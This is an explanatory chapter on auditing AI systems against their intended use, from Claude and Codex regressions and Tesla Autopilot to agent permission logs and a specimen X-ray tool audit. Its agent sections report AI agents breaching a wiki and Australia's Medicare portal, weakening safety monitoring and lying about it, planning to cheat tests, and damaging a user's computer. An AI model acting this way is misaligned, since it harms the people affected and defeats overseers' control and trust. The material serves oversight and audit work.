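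OpenAI had to search much more widely when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. Its product metrics showed no immediate evidence of a decline. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how engineers moved all employees onto the setup that customers used and began tracing individual complaints to the hardware involved. They also checked whether the number of users who stayed each hour varied with factors such as software version, operating system and server cluster.

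The investigation found several small problems but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space (compaction), and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users had also connected more tools to Codex, which made their setups more complex. The engineers ruled out recent prompt changes and web search by testing them separately. User retention is a weak measure of quality because a competitor's launch could also reduce it, but here tests on each type of hardware supported the retention findings.

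Results can change even when the model has not. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model scored three times as high on a set of puzzle games after the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction. To find out which part of a system is responsible, a provider should change one part at a time and rerun the same cases.

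### When to restrict, repair, revalidate or withdraw

Restricting a system's use works when the failures are confined to cases that staff can recognise. If the X-ray tool misses too many collapsed lungs on images from portable machines, the hospital can stop using it for those images and keep it for the rest, even before anyone knows the cause.

To repair the system, someone must first confirm the cause of the failure, ideally by reproducing it and showing that the fix removes it. The provider should then revalidate the system on the failed cases and on a broader set, because a fix for portable machines could make the tool worse on stationary ones. A silent run would show whether the repair works with the live feed. The hospital should also restart its chart at zero, because evidence about the old version is a weak guide to the new one.

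Withdrawal is appropriate when the tool breaches its limit and no restriction or timely repair can make it safe. But the hospital should first compare the tool with whatever would replace it. Suppose the tool's sensitivity falls to 80%, below the 85% limit. If flagged images still wait 15 minutes and the others 63, patients with a collapsed lung would wait about 25 minutes on average, compared with 60 without the tool. Switching it off could therefore do more harm than leaving it on during a short investigation, as long as doctors do not assume that an unflagged image shows no collapsed lung. If the hospital had stopped reading unflagged images, it would immediately need to withdraw the tool or resume reading them.

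### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

A medical device company may need new authorisation from the FDA before it makes a significant change to its product. This requirement can delay a repair or discourage the company from improving its model. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review specified future changes as part of the original application. If the company follows the plan, it can release those changes without a new application.

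Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022. The agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For the X-ray tool, a plan might let the provider retrain the model on images from new portable machines. The protocol could require at least 360 new positives, a lower confidence limit above 85% for sensitivity, and no breach of the limit in any subgroup. The provider would not release a version that failed. Extending the tool to children would change its intended use, so the provider would need a new application.

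With such a plan, the provider can respond to an alarm with an update that the regulator has already considered. The plan is less helpful when the cause of the alarm is unexpected, because it covers only the changes it describes. If the provider reuses one test set for every update, it could gradually fit the model to those images, so the protocol should require new ones.

### Three faults in Claude in 2025

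A drop in the quality of a system's answers is much harder to detect than a failure to answer. An obvious failure to answer occurred on 12 February 2026, when a faulty deployment caused some of ChatGPT's servers to reject requests. Successful requests fell by about 35% at the peak, according to OpenAI (2026), and the incident was over within 20 minutes.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had this problem in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure:

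| Fault | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Began 5 August; fix deployed 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Word selection | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely next piece of text | Began in late August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September |

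The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

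An overall quality score can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose the correct servers give bad answers to 10% of requests and the wrong ones to 30%. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, Anthropic would need to grade about 550,000 requests from before the fault and as many from after it. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 60 requests from each.

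Anthropic gives several reasons its own checks missed the decline. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final results could still look good. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

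The company developed more sensitive evaluations, added tests for unexpected characters, and replaced the approximate method of choosing words with an exact one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users and build tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. Testing the live systems is probably the most important change, because a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect that users' requests are going to a different one.

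### A second decline in 2026

Claude Code's quality fell again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the decline to three product changes. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once after a long pause, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the tool worse at coding.

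The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic had found in tests that it slightly lowered performance and greatly reduced delay. The company judged the decline acceptable, so better statistics would not have settled whether to make the change. But users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and it appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. The instruction to be brief had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers saw a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

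Seven months after the first postmortem, Anthropic's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The company has since promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, run broad evaluations for every change to its system prompt, and release changes that might reduce quality more gradually. A gradual release would help most if Anthropic compared users who have the change with similar users who do not, since the complaints alone were hard to distinguish from normal variation.

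Users also objected to the long wait for an explanation. Some complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, because a detailed account several weeks later cannot help them decide whether to rely on the tool during it. In 2025, too, the full explanation came on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). A provider can tell users it is investigating a possible decline before it knows the cause, so that they can check the system's work more carefully or switch to another tool.

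## How can use, ability or action beyond the intended use be found?

If a children's ward starts using the collapsed-lung tool, a chart of missed cases may not show it. The children's images might not be in the sample that readers check, or the tool might detect enough of the collapsed lungs that the missed cases don't trigger an alarm. To find use beyond the intended use, the hospital needs records of what goes into the tool and what staff do with its output. With general-purpose models and agents, someone also has to test what the model can do and check what it has done.

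### Checks on inputs and settings

The provider excluded children, side views, scanned film and patients who already have a chest drain. Software can screen out children and side views using details in the image file, such as the patient's age. Chest drains are harder to screen out because the file rarely records them. The provider would need a second model to look for drains, and that model would also make mistakes.

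The hospital should count the images that the tool rejects. If 30 rejections a week come from the children's ward, staff there probably think the tool is meant for children. If the number suddenly falls to zero, they may have stopped submitting children's images, or they may have learned that the tool accepts an image when the age field is blank. Counting images with no recorded age would help to show which happened.

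Input checks do not reveal how people use the output. The claims table permits doctors to read flagged images first, as long as a doctor still reads every image. In a typical week the tool leaves 933 of the 1,000 images unflagged. If the log shows that nobody opened 60 of them, staff have started to treat a missing flag as an all-clear, which the claims table does not permit even though every image was within scope.

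A provider can also restrict where the tool is used, for example by connecting it only to the emergency department's X-ray machines. Similarly, a car can check whether it is within its operational design domain. Tesla's Autopilot shows the risk of leaving much of that check to the driver.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed while the driver supervised. The owner's manual warned of limitations on roads other than limited-access highways and in rain, snow or ice, but drivers could still switch the system on in those conditions. In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles that had stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes.

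NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes a close review of 191 crashes. Investigators set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or insufficient information. In about a quarter of the other 106, the main factor appeared to be use in conditions the manual warned about. In about half, the driver had not responded adequately to the road.

A check on road type would not have caught the crashes that prompted the investigation, because all 16 collisions with emergency or road maintenance vehicles happened on controlled-access highways. The intended use also required an attentive driver, and that condition was not met. Tesla's cars checked for hands on the wheel, which is easier to detect than attention, but drivers could pass this check without supervising the car. In the 11 collisions with detailed data, every driver's hands were on the wheel,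 yet none of the drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

NHTSA wrote that misuse by drivers "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly when the design makes the behaviour foreseeable. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars and accepted in the filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

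The regulator, NHTSA, published its evidence the following April in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

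Nobody could calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot, because Tesla did not know about every crash. Its cars mostly reported crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes in police records set off an airbag. A damaged antenna or a poor phone signal could also stop a report. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to Tesla. It therefore relied heavily on the circumstances of individual crashes, including whether an attentive driver could have avoided them.

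The recall consisted of a software update with five parts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) shows that one part made the attention checks stricter as a car approached traffic controls on roads other than highways, but that Tesla did not limit Autopilot to highways. Another part made it clearer to drivers when automatic steering had switched off. This part was optional in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it off again.

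By May 2024, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update, spread across all three crash types from the original investigation. Its tests also found no difference in when the warnings began if something blocked the cabin camera. The update might still have made crashes rarer, so NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without it.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy. This figure shows that Tesla distributed the update successfully, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

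The product's name may have encouraged the misuse. NHTSA thought "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control. California found the name misleading in December 2025, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla then stopped using it in its marketing there. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla ended Autopilot as a product in the US in January 2026. But AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) notes that the change applies only to new cars, so existing owners keep the software.

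### Classifying conversations without reading them

A chatbot's conversations contain no reliable equivalent of a road type or a patient's age. Staff could read conversations to learn how people use the chatbot, but that would invade users' privacy. Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, was an early attempt to learn this while protecting privacy. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Clio then discards groups that come from too few people and checks the rest for private information. Staff can see, for example, that many people want help with job applications, without seeing who those people are.

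In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, even though each conversation looked harmless on its own.

However, discarding small groups can hide the most dangerous uses. If five people in a million ask for help with a weapon, their group will be too small to appear. A provider therefore needs separate detectors for rare, serious misuse, with stricter rules on who may read the flagged conversations.

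In a 2025 study, OpenAI's researchers used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. They excluded users who said they were under 18 and accounts that OpenAI had banned. That is reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but an auditor looking for out-of-scope use would want to include both groups. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. The two figures are based on different categories, so they do not show whether medical use had grown.

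Classification errors matter most when out-of-scope use is rare. Suppose the hospital's chatbot for summarising radiology reports handles 10,000 requests a month, and 100 of them ask for treatment advice, which is out of scope. A classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. It flags 288 requests in total, almost three times the true number of out-of-scope requests. The hospital can correct the total with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but someone still has to check which of the flagged requests are out of scope.

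Vadlamani and colleagues point out that filtering records to match an audit's scope also adds errors to the audit. Suppose 300 (3.0%) of the 9,900 in-scope summaries contain mistakes. Both the chatbot and the classifier may make more mistakes on unusual reports, so 60 of the 300 flawed summaries could be among the 198 that the classifier wrongly removes. The auditor would then find mistakes in 240 of 9,702 summaries, or 2.5%, and the chatbot would look better than it is. An auditor should have people check a random sample of the excluded records before relying on the filter.

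### Chatbots that behave like medical devices

Usage studies can estimate how often people ask for medical help, but they do not show what kind of help the model gives. That help can go beyond the system's intended use even when the provider has instructed the model to limit it.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether two popular language models would produce output like that of a medical device. The FDA had not authorised any language model to support clinical decisions. Under its guidance, some software that informs clinicians does not count as a medical device, for instance if they can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. Software that directs treatment in an emergency is not exempt, partly because the clinician has little time to check it.

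*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that both models readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios, despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidelines. They did so most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions*.

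In the experiment, a written instruction did not dependably restrict the models. The results cannot show how often clinicians act on such advice, because the researchers wrote the scenarios. The models date from 2024, so an auditor should repeat the test on the current product. Out-of-scope advice can still be medically right, and Penn LDI sees a possible role for it in helping people without clinical training during an emergency. That might be a good reason to validate the use, but it is not evidence that the use has been validated.

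Providers and their critics can also disagree about what the intended use is. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions launched in January 2026, is not for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and that the FDA should step in. If they are right, diagnosis with the chatbot is ordinary use of an unregulated device, and inaccurate diagnoses are a shortfall. An auditor would have to settle the intended use before deciding whether to record a shortfall or use beyond what was intended.

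### Testing for new abilities at each release

A provider's risk assessment covers the abilities its testers looked for in one version. A new version may have others, so the provider should repeat the full set of tests at each release, including tests that every earlier version failed. Running the old version on the same tests as the new one shows whether a higher score comes from the model or from a change in the tests.

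The test setup should match what users will have. OpenAI's score on a set of puzzle games tripled when it changed two settings, so new tools or settings can justify another evaluation even if the model stays the same. The number of test attempts also matters, because an attacker may well make 100. If a model can carry out an attack in 2% of attempts, ten attempts have an 18% chance of revealing it, and 100 attempts have an 87% chance.

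Testers should also test the model with and without its safeguards. Testing without them measures what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it or finds a way around the safeguards, while testing with them measures what an ordinary user can get. The company that sells the letter-drafting product can usually test only with the safeguards on, so it should ask the model's provider for the results of tests without them whenever the underlying model changes.

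Testing of Claude Mythos Preview revealed a large increase in hacking ability, which Anthropic judged too risky for general release. In April 2026 the company therefore narrowed the model's intended use and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing.

In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether that ability was as great as feared. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A finding that a model is "better at hacking" would hide this difference. Finding flaws before attackers do greatly helps defenders, while turning known flaws into working attacks more directly endangers anyone slow to install updates.

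Also in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, and this routing needs its own test. An auditor could submit 1,000 requests for help with attacks and count how many the stronger model answers. The auditor could then submit 1,000 requests for help with legitimate security work and count how many the safeguards divert unnecessarily.

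### Comparing an agent's actions with its permissions

An agent can exceed its authority without gaining any new ability. To detect this, an auditor needs records of what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. A useful permission specifies the action, the files or accounts it applies to, the period it covers and the person who approved it. Software can then check each logged action against these permissions.

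Suppose a hospital's agent handles appointments, and the agent's log and the patient database's log together contain 20,000 actions for March:

| Result of the comparison | Actions | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The action matches a permission | 19,940 | The agent stayed within its authority |
| No permission is on file | 45 | The agent exceeded its authority, or staff forgot to record an approval |
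| The agent had permission, but for a different patient | 12 | The agent confused two patients, or the request named the wrong one |
| Only the database's log shows the action | 3 | The agent's log is incomplete |

The auditor should first examine the three actions missing from the agent's log, because they cast doubt on the other 19,997. A spot check would probably miss all three, since a random 1% sample of the actions would have about a 3% chance of including any of them.

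The comparison works only if the permissions reflect what people wanted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent that made changes to a user's computer that left it unusable. Checking its access rights would not have revealed the problem, because the user had given the agent access. The hospital should therefore write down the limits of each task as well as the accounts the agent can open.

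Investigators also need to know why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups the causes into faults in the system, such as its training data; features of the situation, such as hostile instructions on a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. It recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. This text can reveal a plan, but the absence of a plan from the text does not prove that the agent had none.

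### How OpenAI's incidents came to light

In early September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

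OpenAI had known about the posts but considered them similar to examples of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend) that it had already described. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that within days researchers had found traces of unauthorised actions on 12 more websites by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's.

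OpenAI then created a disclosure framework and published its first six reports in mid-September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). It published four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. By then the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

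In the most prominent case, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026). He described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays within the government.

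The portal's operators could have searched their own records in June if they had known what to look for. An auditor should therefore check how quickly a provider notifies the people affected by an incident, as well as how quickly it detects one. The wiki's edit history was also good evidence because OpenAI did not control it.

Readers cannot work out from the 19 cases how often OpenAI's agents exceed their authority, because OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks its agents performed alongside them. The concentration in May and June could reflect a fault in those months or a closer search of those months' logs. Comparing companies by their published incidents would also be misleading, because the counts depend partly on how much each company publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, takes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21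 come from Anthropic's documents, and 13 of those are about Mythos Preview. This could be because Anthropic's agents misbehaved more often or because Anthropic published more.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. An auditor should look for logs on a system the agent cannot alter, and not rely on the agent's own account.

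### Why a better result than promised needs investigation

Suppose the collapsed-lung tool, with a claimed sensitivity of 90%, finds 135 of 139 collapsed lungs over seven weeks, or 97%. A tool with 90% sensitivity would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding that many or more, so something has probably changed, and the hospital should find out what before treating the result as an improvement. A single perfect week would be weak evidence of a change, because a tool with 90% sensitivity would find all 20 of a week's collapsed lungs about one week in eight.

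The cases may have become easier. If the tool finds 99% of large collapses and 81% of small ones, its sensitivity is 90% when the two are equally common and 97% when nine in ten collapses are large, even though it is no better at finding either kind. Breaking the results down by size would show this.

The tool may also have influenced the people who supply the right answers. The claims table requires two radiologists who have not seen the tool's output. Suppose that rule has lapsed, and the radiologists can see the flags. Out of 100 collapsed lungs, the tool flags 90, and the radiologists confirm them all. Reassured by the lack of a flag, they overlook seven of the other ten. The records then show only 93 collapsed lungs, so the tool appears to have found 97% of them when it actually found 90%. The hospital can test for this by having new readers examine a sample of the images without seeing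 the flags.

If the 139 images came from a stored test set, the provider may have trained a new version on some of them. Images taken after training ended would give a fairer result. Language models can also learn test answers during training, because many tests and their solutions are on the internet. Agents may also find a way to pass without doing the task. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, so evaluators should inspect a sample of successes as closely as failures.

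A real improvement in sensitivity may come with more false alarms. If someone lowered the alert threshold, the tool would catch more collapsed lungs but also flag more clear images. If specificity fell to 85%, below the 90% acceptance limit, the tool would wrongly flag 147 images a week instead of 49. The version log should show whether the threshold changed. If it did not, and specificity has not fallen, the improvement may simply come from new machines that take clearer X-rays.

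Even then, the result supports only the use that the hospital measured. If a manager had doctors stop reading unflagged images because the tool now misses so few collapsed lungs, nobody would read the X-rays of the patients it still missed. With 20 collapsed lungs a week and a sensitivity of 97%, that would be about 31 patients a year. The result also would not show that the tool works on children, because none of the 139 images came from a child. Using the tool in either way would create a new intended use, which needs its own claims, acceptance limits and validation, and may bring new legal duties.

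## What should an audit report contain?

After a quarter of use, the hospital has test results, logs and alarm records for its collapsed-lung tool. Most people who rely on the tool will never see that material. They need a report that tells them what the auditor checked, what was wrong and who has to fix it. The auditor could set it out in this order:

| Part | Contents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Provider, product, version, alert threshold and other settings | Results for one version may not hold for the next |
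| Intended use and claims | The provider's own wording, then the claims the auditor tested | Readers can see which parts of the advertised use nobody tested |
| Period and sites | Dates, hospitals and number of images | Performance can differ between hospitals and seasons |
| Criteria | Measures, acceptance limits and the date on which someone set them | Readers can check that nobody moved the limit afterwards |
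| Auditor, payer and access | Names, qualifications, fees, other business with the provider, and the records and systems open to the auditor | Readers can judge how freely the auditor worked |
| Evidence examined and refused | Documents, logs and tests, plus anything the auditor asked for and did not get | A refusal can matter more than the documents supplied |
| Methods | How the auditor chose cases and obtained the right answers | Another auditor could repeat the work |
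| Results | Counts, intervals and subgroups | An average can hide a group for whom the tool fails |
| Findings | One entry for each problem | Different people may have to fix different problems |
| Overall opinion and assurance level | A short conclusion and how much confidence the auditor offers in it | Many readers will look at nothing else |
| Corrective actions and reply | Owners, deadlines and the provider's objections | Readers can follow up and hear the other side |
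| Limits | What the auditor did not test | Readers are less likely to stretch the conclusion |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that would end the conclusions sooner | The tool and its patients will change |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter list for audits of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models: scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and documentation. These audits cover whole companies, so "scope" means categories of risk, such as misuse or theft of a model. An audit against an intended use also has to identify the version of the system, the period covered and the claims tested, because the same tool could pass in one hospital and fail in another.

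The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers a more detailed model. It requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The auditors check whether a service meets its legal obligations, some of which concern the algorithms that recommend posts or select advertisements. Meeting those obligations is different from performing as claimed, but the companies have to publish the reports, so outsiders can see how the rules work in practice.

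These audits will soon cover a general-purpose chatbot. The EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for DSA audits, starts the first audited period four months after the Commission notifies the company. ChatGPT's should begin around December 2026, with a report due within a year.

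### What the auditor examined, and who paid

A version number is useful only if it matches the software that the hospital runs. Galdon Clavell suggests checking whether a digital signature covers the whole software package, because such a signature would reveal any later alteration. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI suggests logging who changed a system, under what authority and why. For a general-purpose model, the auditor should also record the instructions, tools and safeguards around it.

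The DSA rules require each audited period to start where the last one ended, so no weeks go unexamined. Auditors must also document temporary breaches, which a quarterly average can hide. Suppose the X-ray tool catches 90% of 220 collapsed lungs in 11 weeks, but only 60% of 40 in the other two because of a server fault. Over the quarter it catches 222 of 260, just above the 85% limit. The auditor should still report the two bad weeks, when the tool missed 16 patients but would have missed about four at its usual rate.

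The European Commission's template asks for each team member's name, responsibilities and qualifications, and a declaration of interests. The company must also attach its contract with the auditor. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor's payment should not depend on the result. They note that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor could easily report the percentage of its fees that comes from the company it is auditing.

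An audit report should list the documents that the auditor requested but did not receive, as well as those received. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that when FTI Consulting audited the social network X, the company said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it. The auditor should record the reason the company gave for each missing document and distinguish refusals from accidents, such as a hospital deleting a log after 30 days.

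### Criteria that readers can check

Many auditors follow the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for audits of things other than past financial results. It requires an audit's criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. The first DSA audits followed this standard, but their criteria often gave readers little to check.

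In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY copied the text of the law and sometimes added a definition from Facebook's owner, Meta. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) attributes this to the two firms' contract, which said that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. The choice of definition can greatly affect what an audit finds. For example, the DSA bans advertising based on profiles of users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's auditors interpreted this as referring to the age that users state. Under that criterion, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult, so the audit could not detect profile-based ads shown to that child.

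Publishing a company's definitions at least lets others dispute them. Holznagel learned from the Facebook report that the company considers 72 hours a "timely" response to a complaint. He also learned that Facebook blocks a frequent offender's content for 24 hours only after seven infringements in a year, which he considers surprisingly lenient.

The DSA rules also require auditors to describe the tests they planned, any later changes to the plan, and why they chose their sample size. Published descriptions can still lack detail. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how the service separates minors from adults, but Solarova and colleagues found no accuracy figure or method. The confidential annexes may give more detail. Brundage and colleagues propose judging a description by whether another auditor with the full report and the same access could reproduce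 the key steps.

Auditors deciding what to examine can use a catalogue from the NAO, the UK's national audit office, and its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. It lists risks and expected controls for each stage of a public-sector AI system's life, from data quality to change control and live monitoring. A companion tool helps auditors collect evidence. The catalogue makes it harder to overlook a stage, but the auditor would still need the hospital's own acceptance limits to decide whether the X-ray tool is good enough.

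### Results for one quarter

The specimen audit covers 1 July to 30 September 2026. The hospital took 13,000 chest X-rays of adults, of which 260, each from a different patient, showed a collapsed lung. Two radiologists who had not seen the tool's output read every image. These are the results for sensitivity, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Collapsed lungs flagged | Sensitivity | Interval |
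|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 200 of 260 | 77% | 71% to 82% |
| Fixed machines | 145 of 160 | 91% | 85% to 94% |
| Portable machines | 55 of 100 | 55% | 45% to 64% |
| Women | 98 of 127 | 77% | 69% to 84% |
| Men | 102 of 133 | 77% | 69% to 83% |
| Under 65 | 110 of 142 | 77% | 70% to 84% |
| 65 and over | 90 of 118 | 76% | 68% to 83% |

The tool fell below the 85% limit for women, men and both age groups, but the auditor should not report these as four more findings. All four groups include patients who had portable X-rays, and machine type explains the low figures better than age or sex does.

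The auditor should also include the results that favour the provider. The tool correctly left 12,103 of the 12,740 clear images unflagged, so its specificity was 95%, as claimed. This helps explain why doctors might not have noticed the problem. Of the tool's 837 flags, 24% were correct, which is close to the 27% doctors would expect if the tool met its claims.

The tool still shortened waits for patients with a collapsed lung. If the wait was 15 minutes for flagged images and 63 minutes for the others, these patients waited about 26 minutes on average, compared with 60 without the tool.

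### Three specimen findings

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, presents its findings in a simple table. The table has columns for the expected control, the failure to meet it, the recommendation and a priority of urgent, high, medium or low. It has no columns for an owner or a deadline, and its priorities reflect risks to compliance with data protection law. The examples below add an owner and a deadline, and use the same four priority levels for harm to patients.

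**Finding A: the tool misses too many collapsed lungs**

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Sensitivity of at least 85%, overall and in every subgroup |
| Evidence | The tool flagged 200 of 260 collapsed lungs, or 77% (interval 71% to 82%) |
| Likely cause | Noisier images from new portable machines, which account for 45 of the 60 misses; the provider has not yet confirmed this |
| People affected | 60 patients whom the tool missed, 21 more than the limit would allow; they waited about 48 minutes longer than flagged patients |
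| Severity | Urgent, because a severe collapse can kill during the extra wait |
| Decision | Shortfall. Radiologists read every portable image first, flagged or not. The provider repairs and revalidates the tool |
| Owner | Head of radiology for the reading order; provider for the repair |
| Deadline | New reading order on 12 October 2026, the day of the report; cause confirmed by 26 October; repaired version validated by 11 January 2027 |

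The whole interval lies below the limit, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. If the tool's true sensitivity were 85%, it would catch 200 or fewer of 260 cases less than once in 1,000 quarters.

Switching the tool off for portable images would lengthen the wait for those that show a collapsed lung, because even at 55% sensitivity the tool cuts that wait to about 37 minutes on average. If the hospital takes 1,500 portable X-rays a quarter, reading them all before other images would mean about 16 a day, which is probably manageable.

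The auditor should also ask why the problem lasted a whole quarter. At a miss rate of 23%, the hospital's cumulative-sum chart should have raised an alarm within about a month. If it did and nobody responded, the lack of response is a separate finding with a different owner.

**Finding B: what the auditor would write if the tool had caught 213**

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Sensitivity of at least 85%; the provider claims 90% |
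| Evidence | The tool flagged 213 of 260 collapsed lungs, or 82% (interval 77% to 86%) |
| Likely cause | Unknown; chance could explain the gap between the result and the limit |
| People affected | 47 patients whom the tool missed; the limit would allow 39 |
| Severity | High until the hospital has more evidence |
| Decision | The evidence does not establish whether the tool meets the limit. It does contradict the provider's claim. Use continues while a doctor reads every image, and the hospital tests the tool on 600 more collapsed lungs from stored images |
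| Owner | Hospital's quality manager for the test; provider for correcting the claim |
| Deadline | Claim corrected by 26 October 2026; test results by 9 November |

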